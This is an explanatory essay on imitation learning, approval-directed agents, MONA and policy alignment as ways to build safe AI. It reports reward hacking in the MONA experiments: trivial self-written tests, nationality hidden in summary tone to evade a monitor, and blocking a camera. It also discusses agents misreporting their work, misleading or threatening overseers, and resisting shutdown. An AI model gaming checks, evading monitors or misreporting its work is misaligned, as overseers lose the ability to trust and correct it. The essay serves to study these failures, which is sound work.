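In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's work by arguing that imitating a human exactly demands more of an AI than outperforming one. For example, it is easier to build a program that would beat the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Eli, a reader who posted notes on the critique, explains that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but very few to be indistinguishable from them.

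Yudkowsky infers that a machine able to imitate people perfectly would probably be smarter than any of them, since it would need all their abilities as well as its own. That would make perfect imitation a poor first step towards safe AI, because somebody would have to build a very powerful system to achieve it. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't realistic and says that his plans don't depend on it.

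How far an imperfect copy can be trusted depends heavily on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that was identical to him except for being five IQ points less intelligent. He would not trust a copy merely because human judges couldn't tell it from the original, since it might differ in any way the judges can't detect. Christiano accepts that imitating a person is often harder than reaching the same goal directly. But he notes in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that engineers already deal with this difficulty, and he doesn't expect it to become radically worse as AI systems improve.

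### Small errors add up over a long task

Even a machine capable of copying a person has to learn how from a limited set of demonstrations. Standard methods for learning from examples assume that a system will meet the same kinds of situations in use as in training. This assumption fails for an imitator because its own actions affect which situations it meets next. For example, a car might be trained on recordings of a driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. If the car drifts slightly to one side, it reaches a position that the recordings barely cover. Its predictions are worse there, so it may drift further.

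Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the imitator has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert visits. In the worst case, a mistake ruins that step and all later ones. A mistake at the first of T steps then costs T, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most

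ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

Suppose an AI copying a human has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If each mistake also spoils every later step, the AI loses about 5 steps on average. If each mistake spoils only its own step, the average loss is 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss when mistakes spoil later steps, but only doubles it when they don't.

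One remedy is to let the imitator practise while the expert is available. Ross and Bagnell propose two algorithms in which the expert's policy controls the first episodes and the learned policy gradually takes over. The algorithms improved performance in a racing game and in *Mario Bros.* Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a better-known successor, DAgger, in 2011. The imitator acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the imitator trains on her answers. This would teach the car to steer back to the middle of the lane.

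DAgger works best when mistakes are easy to correct. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures this with μ, the most loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The upper bound on DAgger's loss grows with μ times the length of the task. If μ is small, the bound grows linearly with the task's length. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, μ may be as large as the task is long, and the quadratic growth returns.

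Researchers had long taken the quadratic bound as evidence that interactive methods were fundamentally better than behaviour cloning from recordings. Foster and colleagues showed that much of this gap came from the way the analysis measured errors. Let H be the length of the task, R the largest total reward available, n the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate policies. Leaving out constants, the bounds on the loss for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation are:

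- R × H × log|Π| / n, if training counts the steps where the copy and the expert differ
- R × log|Π| / n, if training uses the logarithmic loss

The logarithmic loss penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the expert did. With this loss, Foster and colleagues can bound the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a demonstration, instead of adding up a separate risk for each step. When each step can earn up to one unit of reward, the maximum total reward R equals the number of steps H, and the new bound on lost reward grows with H rather than H².

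The result requires that the candidates include the expert's own policy and that a single rule cover all steps, rather than a separate rule for each. If the expert's choices vary in the same situation, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. This matters for imitating people, because their choices vary and their exact policy is unlikely to be among the candidates. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, longer tasks did not increase the loss once the total reward was held to a fixed scale. However, the experts in those experiments were trained AI systems, and the results for language generation were less clear.

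Copying is also harder when actions vary continuously. An AI can choose exactly the same chess move as an expert, but when it copies a driver, its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when both the expert and the imitator follow simple policies. This is a worst-case result, and the walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth.

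*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites proof that changing the learning procedure alone can't stop errors from growing exponentially, and studies two other remedies. Engineers can collect demonstrations from a wider range of situations, or they can use action chunking, in which the imitator predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before observing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) disputes many researchers' explanation that chunking helps because it leaves fewer decisions at which to go wrong. It finds that "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an earlier state, perform about as well as chunking even though they make just as many decisions as ordinary policies. In the paper's theoretical model, an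 ordinary copy's error can grow as 2^H over H steps, while chunks of k actions reduce this to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion, which is still too large to provide a useful guarantee.

### Mistaking the effects of an action for its causes

An imitator can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive from a camera showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The imitator can predict most of the driver's braking from this light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the car drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has pressed the brake, so the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard had been covered during training, the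 same system would have learned to brake based on what was on the road.

The driver's recent movements can mislead an imitator in the same way, because people usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. de Haan and colleagues report results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the realistic driving environment of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One imitator had access to the car's recent path and the other didn't:

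| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The imitator with more information predicted the driver better but drove much worse, so wrong guesses about a person's policy aren't always easy to detect. Checking the imitators' predictions against more recordings of the driver would have favoured the one that drove worse. To find the fault, the engineers had to let the imitator drive, or ask the driver what she would do in situations she hadn't caused herself.

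de Haan and colleagues base their remedy on such tests. They train one network that can act on any subset of the available observations, each subset being a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. To choose between the hypotheses, they either ask the expert about the situations where the hypotheses disagree most, or run the resulting policies and compare their total rewards. In two simple control tasks, the second option identified the true causes after tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked there and needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took tens of thousands in one of the tasks. But on the Atari games, asking the expert proved ineffective and only the comparison of rewards helped. A system that needs a reward signal to choose between policies is no longer learning from the person's choices alone. The method also needs observations that separate neatly into distinct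 factors, and it had succeeded only in fairly simple simulations.

Later work looked for remedies that require neither questions nor rewards. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting situation of each demonstration and uses the results to hide misleading observations from the imitator. On two small control tasks, the imitator performed almost as well as one whose misleading observations the researchers had removed by hand. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) found that planning ahead made an imitator much less vulnerable to irrelevant information such as its previous action.

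### Demonstrators who know more than the imitator

People often act on information that an AI imitating them never receives. Christiano answered that the AI can predict the person's behaviour from its own observations. This works for a single choice, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how it can go wrong over a sequence of choices.

In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one box contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator without this information can only open each box half the time, and more demonstrations won't help. Once it has picked a box, the imitator also wrongly predicts a prize with certainty, because the box the demonstrator opened always contained the prize. But the imitator's own choice was random and revealed nothing about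 where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

The imitator has updated its probabilities with the wrong formula. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the imitator observes afterwards. If a knowledgeable demonstrator chose the action, then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), makes the action count as evidence about the hidden fact. If the imitator chose the action without knowing the fact, it should drop that factor. In causal inference terms, it should treat its own actions as interventions, written do(a), and learn only from their results.

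A second example shows how the mistake can persist. A gambler chooses between five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That should lower its probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if it also treats its own choice as evidence, the choice is six-to-one evidence for machine 3, while the loss is only three-to-one evidence against it. The probability rises to 33%, and the imitator becomes more likely to play machine 3 again. Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of imitator three times for twenty rounds. Two of the three that treated their actions as evidence ended up playing a wrong machine most of the time, whereas all three that treated their actions as interventions found the best one.

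Language models can make the same mistake when they continue a conversation. In their training text, someone who states what is on a menu has usually read it. A model that guesses "cheeseburgers" may then treat its own sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu, and keep repeating the claim after the customer has corrected it. The effect is small when the available information already makes the hidden fact clear, which Ortega and colleagues think is true in many practical cases.

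Their remedy is to change the training. The imitator chooses and carries out its own action, and then the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what she would have done. The less probability the imitator gave to her action, the larger its penalty. Because the imitator's own choices carry no information about the hidden fact during this training, it learns not to treat them as clues. DAgger also asks the expert about situations the imitator has reached, but its benefit shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. By contrast, when the demonstrator has hidden information, even a perfect predictor trained on recordings treats its own choices as clues.

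Ortega and colleagues regard the problem as open when only recordings of the demonstrator are available. Suppose a recording shows the demonstrator opening box 1, but the imitator picks box 2. The recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably in box 2 on that occasion. The imitator's designers would have to add assumptions about what the demonstrator knew.

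*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tests a partial remedy that doesn't require more demonstrations. A model learned from experts who knew a padlock's combination and always opened it on the first try. When the model played by itself, it entered a wrong code and predicted that the lock would open. Training it further on records of its own games reduced such delusions. Ortega and colleagues had warned that training a language model on its own output would only confirm its errors. The difference may be that a record of a padlock game includes the lock's response, whereas a false sentence about a menu can enter the training data uncorrected.

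## What if the AI does what the human would approve of?

A robot that can only stack blocks slowly has no good way to copy a person who stacks them fast, but it could easily earn her approval. If she compared the options, she would rate a slow, complete stack far above a collapse. Christiano's approval-directed agent chooses by predicted ratings like these:

a* = argmax E[V(a) | e], over all available actions a

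Here V(a) is the rating the overseer would give action a after reflection, and e is the agent's epistemic state. The overseer only has to recognise a good action, as Nora might if she saw the plan for forty bonds.

### Rating actions before the results are in

An agent that pursues outcomes plays the chess move most likely to win, even if nobody understands it, while an approval-directed agent plays the move its overseer would think best. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano again calls the AI Arthur and the human Hugh. The quality of Arthur's decisions can't exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because an action has to look good to both of them.

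Hugh could make the decisions himself, but he still benefits from delegating them to Arthur because his ratings are hypothetical. Arthur predicts them, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once while he does something else, and each prediction can assume that Hugh spent hours thinking about a choice Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. Hugh can also rate steps much smaller than a chess move. If he rates Arthur's choices about which line of play to examine next, Arthur may make billions of carefully considered small decisions and end up playing far better than Hugh.

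Hugh doesn't need to know how an action will turn out, either. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the AI well, the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. She needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". Rating outcomes could be much harder for her, because a complete outcome might include billions of years of history in societies that nobody alive would understand.

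An overseer who knows more than the agent has to rate actions carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests two corrections and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can base his ratings on Arthur's information, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995, Arthur takes the detour.

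The second correction puts something like Hugh's utilities into the ratings, but Arthur never has to separate them from Hugh's beliefs. Under policy alignment, by contrast, Arthur calculates the best action from both.

### How badly can the AI misjudge people?

Christiano gives an apathetic overseer as an example of a mistake that merely makes the agent perform poorly. If Hugh, the overseer, rated everything superficially, Arthur, the agent, would do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice. Hugh could also change his mind about things that designers might otherwise have to settle in advance, such as the AI's prior or its theory of rational choice. An approval-directed agent would replace a bad prior if the overseer would approve, whereas another kind of agent might protect it against correction.

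Likewise, suppose users tell an AI to switch itself off, and it calculates that it could serve them better by continuing to run. It still shuts down if they would approve of its shutting down. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* also gives the example of honesty. The AI wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to. The author warns that this is much more complicated than it sounds.

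In *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that an AI that does what its user would approve of is robust to faults in its model of people, and that the same holds for imitators and systems that learn a user's short-term preferences. Even the vaguest model would predict that people wouldn't approve of being killed. A model with smaller faults should still predict that they want the AI to ask what to do and not to manipulate them, and their answers can then correct the faults. Christiano describes a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right behaviour, so designers only have to land somewhere inside it.

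Yudkowsky doubts that a machine would generalise from human behaviour so conveniently, an objection Christiano summarises in a comment on the Arbital version of the post. A system trained to predict people might learn the rule that they take and approve of whichever action maximises expected utility. To apply this rule, it needs a utility function, a prior and a decision theory, and its versions of these won't exactly match people's. If killing the users maximises expected utility on the machine's versions, it predicts that they would approve and kills them.

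Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thought such a prediction would be plainly wrong, and comically so to a person, so the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error or at least be unsure. He did ask how much the error seems obvious only because we are humans predicting other humans, and he admitted that his reply didn't fully capture his position.

In a comment on the same post, Ryan Carey distinguished sampling actions from optimising over them. He agreed that actions close to what people normally do may well be good enough, but said that an agent searching for the highest score can find extreme actions that nobody foresaw. Suppose the AI's model badly overrates one harmful action in a million. An agent that picks at random from typical human actions will almost never choose one. An agent that searches ten million options for the highest rating will find about ten,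 and will favour them because the model overrates them. So the model has to be accurate about the strangest actions the search can reach, as well as ordinary ones. That accuracy seems achievable when the harm is killing the user, which is Christiano's example, but it is much harder to achieve for harms that people themselves have trouble recognising.

### Misleading the rater

An agent that maximises ratings also seems to have a reason to get ratings it doesn't deserve. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice lists this among the main doubts about the approach, asking why an agent that is still maximising something wouldn't trick the overseer.

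Part of Christiano's answer is that Arthur predicts whether Hugh would approve of an action before taking it. An ordinary reward maximiser benefits from anything that raises its reward, including pressuring the person who enters it. Threatening Hugh might raise his later ratings, but Hugh wouldn't approve of the threat, so Arthur doesn't make it.

This protects Hugh only from actions that Arthur carries out. If Arthur learns from real ratings, Hugh has to look at some of the proposals. Christiano concedes that Arthur's search may then find proposals that distort Hugh's judgement as soon as Hugh reads them, and notes that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

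His more ambitious answer is to use approval inside the agent too. Before choosing an action, Arthur has to decide which options to consider and which calculations to run. If Hugh's approval guides these internal decisions, Arthur won't look for proposals that exploit Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for them.

Approval can't guide every internal step, because predicting what Hugh would approve of also takes calculation. At the lowest level, the program just follows its instructions. More seriously, designers may not control how the agent makes its internal decisions. Christiano warns that if they try out many candidate agents and keep the ones that score well, an agent that maximises approval in the tests may not do so elsewhere. In 2014 he thought it fairly unlikely that people would build advanced AI by such a search, but training a large neural network comes close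 to one. Designers might therefore aim for internal approval, but it remains unclear how they would achieve it, which Christiano thought was probably the most important question for further research.

Another obstacle to deception, IssaRice points out, is that an approval-directed agent chooses one action at a time, so it can carry out a deception of several steps only if every step earns approval. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a single action. It could be as small as moving one file, but Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one action, and a great deal could happen within it.

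### When the overseer knows too little

The agent may mislead the human without searching for ways to do so. Suppose Nora's assistant recommends a fund and reports that it compared forty funds, when it looked at only three. The assistant has a record of what it did, but Nora sees only the report and rates it highly. If the assistant is trained on her ratings, it learns that false reports get high ratings. Researchers use the term "informed oversight" for the problem of giving the overseer enough of the agent's information to judge its work.

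In the hypothetical version of approval-direction, a designer can specify that Nora knows everything the assistant knows, but with real ratings, somebody has to tell her what it knows. Christiano suggests giving overseers time to examine the agent's reasoning, and approving internal changes only if people can still understand the result. He also wants the agent to consult the real overseer occasionally in high-stakes settings, even when its predictions are right, so that it will ask when they are wrong.

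Christiano thinks it would be fine for the overseer to take days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds, and other AI systems could help her. But in practice her reflection would have to be fairly short, perhaps a week of work with such systems, and he considers it an open question whether that would leave her well enough informed.

An overseer can limit the harm from her ignorance by approving only of actions whose benefits she can see. She may then reject some excellent plans, but an agent gains nothing by preparing a trick whose purpose she doesn't understand.

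### MONA: approval as a training method

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. They describe Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar target.

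Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose an action a in situation s by maximising different quantities:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards, usually discounted
- **MONA:** r(s, a) + A(s, a)

r and A are the step reward and the approval reward that Lindner described on AXRP. The overseer sets A without seeing the results, but can still consider an action's likely long-term effects, even though the training optimizes only for the current step's reward. In most of the experiments, the researchers implemented MONA by splitting each recorded episode into single steps and training on each step as if it were a complete episode.

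Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

They compared the methods in three environments, each with a hack built in. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step could reinforce the first step.

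In the test-driven development experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For example, when the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Easy tests earned no extra reward when the agent wrote them. They increased the reward only later, when it wrote code to pass them, so MONA never reinforced them. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

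The model already coded well, so the researchers had told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

**Loan applications.** The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

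The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored higher. Both almost completely avoided penalties from a monitor that looked for references to nationality. The ordinary agent hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Changing only the applicants' nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, but not the MONA agent's.

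The monitor probably didn't teach the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary agent still used tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. It was meant to push in one box, after which the camera would end the episode. But it could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. MONA agents learned the intended behaviour, while agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to block the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that started out blocking the camera.

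*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's data. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. The approval ratings in this test were unusually good, though, because the original team had calculated them from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a human could supply such ratings.

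With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed to plan over more steps to perform well, but some planning horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval, but without approval the agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task.

The researchers also tested two agents bidding against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, but the agents never colluded consistently, so the comparison was inconclusive.

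### Approval that depends on results

Short-sighted training can fail if the overseer sees an action's results before she rates it, because her approval then depends on those results. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan environment. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result determined the summary's approval. Even with short-sighted training, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because a suitable tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

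In general, they expect approval to be less safe the more it depends on results. In the safest arrangement, the overseer imagines completing the task herself and approves only of actions that would help her do it. This excludes many useful actions, so they usually prefer her to judge whether an action would help the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. She could use a prediction market instead, but the traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the hack without knowing about it. At the other extreme, she waits for the final reward and passes it back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

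Even approval given in advance depends on what the overseer values. If she approves of any action she expects to produce more berries, she may approve of collecting land, tools and money. The agent then pursues resources much as a berry-maximising agent would, until she sees a step she dislikes. Approval-direction stops a dangerous plan only if she can recognise at least one necessary step as bad, or sees no reason for the agent to take it.

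### What MONA costs and what it leaves out

MONA almost always earns less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning that works as intended, because it doesn't optimise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from Go. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder wouldn't have approved of it, so MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. A Go program is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want, so MONA would sacrifice skill for little benefit. In the programming experiment, where the reward was faulty, the MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent but did better work.

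MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. Designers can make the steps smaller, but then the overseer has more of them to judge. MONA removes a reason for long-term hacking, but a model may still hack this way because of tendencies it acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo for this risk.

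They recommended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate, but considered better monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind strategy paper, similarly accepts that a very capable agent could still exploit approval feedback, but expects short-sighted training to give it much less opportunity to do so.

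Heath examined what happens when the approval is less than perfect. He reran the simplest version of Camera Dropbox and then replaced the exact approval with two small statistical models, trained on sample episodes. One estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other the chance that it would lead to a hack, and the difference between them served as the approval. The last row shows his best run:

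| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval (original data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked in the evaluation, but it also failed the task about 88% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so this one may have avoided hacking only because it was incompetent. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his results come from single runs. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task or to block the camera.

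## Should the AI act on the human's beliefs or on its own?

Policy alignment replaces the overseer's rating with a calculation based on her utilities and her probabilities. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski compares his proposal with value learning in the simplest possible case, where the human is perfectly rational and the value learner already knows her exact utility function. The two AIs then differ only in whose probabilities they use:

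- Value learning: choose the action a that maximises Σ P_R(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)
- Policy alignment: choose the action a that maximises Σ P_H(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)

The sums run over all complete states of the world, s. U_H is the human's utility function, P_H gives the human's probabilities, and P_R gives the AI's (R for robot). "R(e) = a" means that the AI takes action a when in epistemic state e. If the human reasons causally, the conditional probability becomes the probability that s would result if the AI took a.

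Suppose that moving Nora's savings into the fund is worth 10 to her if the fund succeeds and −10 if it fails, and that leaving them in the deposit account is worth 0. The assistant gives the fund a 0.9 probability of success, and Nora gives it 0.1. The expected utility of moving the money is then:

- Value learning: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = +8
- Policy alignment: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

The value learner moves the money and the policy-aligned assistant leaves it where it is. Nora's 0.1 is her probability of success if the assistant moves the money after seeing everything it has seen, so it already reflects her opinion of the assistant's judgement.

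A policy-aligned AI still needs its own beliefs because it has to estimate Nora's probabilities and utilities, which it can't observe directly. Demski considers whether the same kind of disagreement could return here, but thinks the danger is smaller because the AI won't carry out a plan it knows Nora would strongly object to, however good the plan looks by its own probabilities. It goes wrong only if it misjudges Nora, whereas a value learner can go wrong by misjudging the fund even if it knows her aims perfectly.

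### Why the AI needn't separate beliefs from utilities

In Jeffrey's decision theory, the policy-alignment sum is Nora's utility for the proposition that the assistant, in its present state, moves the money. A Jeffrey-Bolker rotation changes that number but not how she ranks propositions, so the same action always ranks highest. Researchers at MIRI sometimes call probability and utility together "probutility", and Demski argues that the AI needs to learn only this.

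The value-learning sum combines Nora's utilities with somebody else's probabilities, so rotating her numbers can change the result. The table shows one rotation, assuming Nora originally thought the assistant was equally likely to move the money or leave it. Leaving it is worth 0 in both columns.

| | Original numbers | Rotated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's probability of success if the assistant moves the money | 0.1 | 0.7 |
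| Utility if the fund succeeds | 10 | 10 |
| Utility if the fund fails | −10 | −210 |
| Expected utility of moving, policy alignment | −8 | −56 |
| Expected utility of moving, value learning | +8 | −12 |

In the rotated column, Nora is fairly hopeful about the fund but dreads losing her savings. Both columns represent the same preferences, so a policy-aligned assistant leaves the money alone in both. A value learner that assigns the fund a 0.9 probability of success moves the money under one column and leaves it under the other.

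Like the rotated Tom, the rotated Nora treats an action as evidence, since she still gives the fund only a 0.1 chance if the assistant leaves the money alone. Unlike a policy-aligned AI, a value learner needs somebody to correctly reject the rotated numbers for that reason.

### How the proposal resembles updateless decision theory

In both formulas, the AI compares rules of the form "in state e, do a" from a fixed starting point, without first updating its probabilities on e. Demski took this approach from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Some agents can predict that they will dislike their own later decisions, and UDT avoids this conflict by having an agent choose every action according to its initial prior. Policy alignment applies the same idea to a conflict between an AI and a person, using the person's point of view in place of that of the AI's earlier self.

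An updateless agent usually behaves as if it had learned from evidence. Unless somebody is predicting the AI's behaviour, what it does in state e affects only the worlds where it reaches e, so only the human's probabilities for those worlds matter. If Nora believes that a certain kind of audit report usually precedes a collapse, an assistant that has read such a report will treat a collapse as likely. For the same reason, the calculation in the savings example could use probabilities that already took the evidence into account.

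Updateless reasoning can give different answers when somebody does predict the AI's behaviour, and Demski's first case relies on this. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega offers a game based on a coin flip. Demski replaces the coin flip with a digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the player for $100. If it is even, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 in the odd case.

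The human knows at most a hundred digits of pi, and the digit in Omega's game comes much later, so for her a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The AI started up with the first million digits in its prior. If the digit is odd, the value learner gives the even case zero probability, so it expects paying only to lose $100 and refuses, even though the human wants it to pay. If Omega approaches her instead, the value learner may even try to stop her from playing. Demski lets the value learner reason updatelessly too, so ordinary updating doesn't explain its refusal.

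Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that an AI should stop people from playing games it knows they will lose. He also asked why the AI couldn't follow the argument for paying too, if it were a good one. Demski replied that the argument works only for a player whose prior leaves the digit uncertain. If the prior makes it certain that Omega will ask for money, the player gains nothing by paying, so the answer depends on whose prior the AI uses. Shah still found it strange that a person who knew her AI knew the digit wouldn't want it to intervene. Demski accepted that the case wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks people shouldn't pay in counterfactual mugging, and offered another.

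Omega puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and the AI can take all of the money or half of it. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. Omega is a fairly simple program that can predict a more powerful AI because it uses a stronger logic. The AI's prior includes a short proof of what Omega does.

A value learner already knows how much is in the box, so taking half only loses money. It takes everything, as Omega predicted, and gets $10. A human without the proof sees the choice differently. If she thinks Omega's prediction is correct with probability p, the two options are worth:

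- Half: 500p + 5(1 − p) dollars
- All: 10p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars

Taking half is better if p is more than about 0.67. An AI that acts on the beliefs of someone who trusts Omega that much takes half and gets $500. Demski wrote in his comment that the policy-aligned AI might well take "all the money". The argument requires the AI to take half, and Shah asked whether Demski meant that.

Shah also doubted that the case was coherent, because Omega's action depends on the AI's policy. A proof of what Omega does is therefore also a proof of what the AI will do, which leaves the AI nothing to decide. Demski answered that the AI might not recognise it as a proof about its own action, especially if Omega uses different axioms. The AI can then know the prediction without knowing its own choice, and its probabilities no longer connect the two. Shah thought that a value learner without the proof in its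 prior could get the $500, given a good decision theory. Demski agreed, as long as the learner's prior still contained enough for it to understand the game.

### Choosing a prior with the right amount of knowledge

In both games, the AI seems to start with too much knowledge, but a designer can also give it too little. Demski considers the Solomonoff distribution, a general prior that gives more probability to worlds that a shorter computer program can generate and contains no specific information about our world. Some strange worlds will have a higher prior probability than ours, and one of them might contain beings like Omega who offer to maximise human utility in their own world if the AI serves alien values in most others, including ours. An updateless value learner might accept, because the human utility gained in the more probable world outweighs what people lose in ours.

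Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is likely, but he finds it plausible that some strange worlds would be probable enough to support a similar one. A policy-aligned AI wouldn't accept such a bargain unless people would approve of it.

Demski concludes that the AI should be updateless with respect to the human's prior. People know enough about the world to reject an absurd bargain, but they don't know the distant digits of pi or the contents of Omega's box. Using the human's prior might also avoid an unsolved problem in decision theory, which is how an agent can be updateless about mathematical facts without forgetting so much that it behaves absurdly. Demski calls this advantage very speculative. It also seems partly accidental, because a human who happened to know the digit of pi would refuse to pay, and so would her policy-aligned AI.

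The case of Nora's fund doesn't require a predictor or an alien bargain, so it is probably more important in practice. It does require the AI and the human to disagree strongly and have no time to resolve the disagreement. Demski accepts that a value learner might have prevented this situation, since it could know that people want to be involved in big decisions and could set up safeguards in advance.

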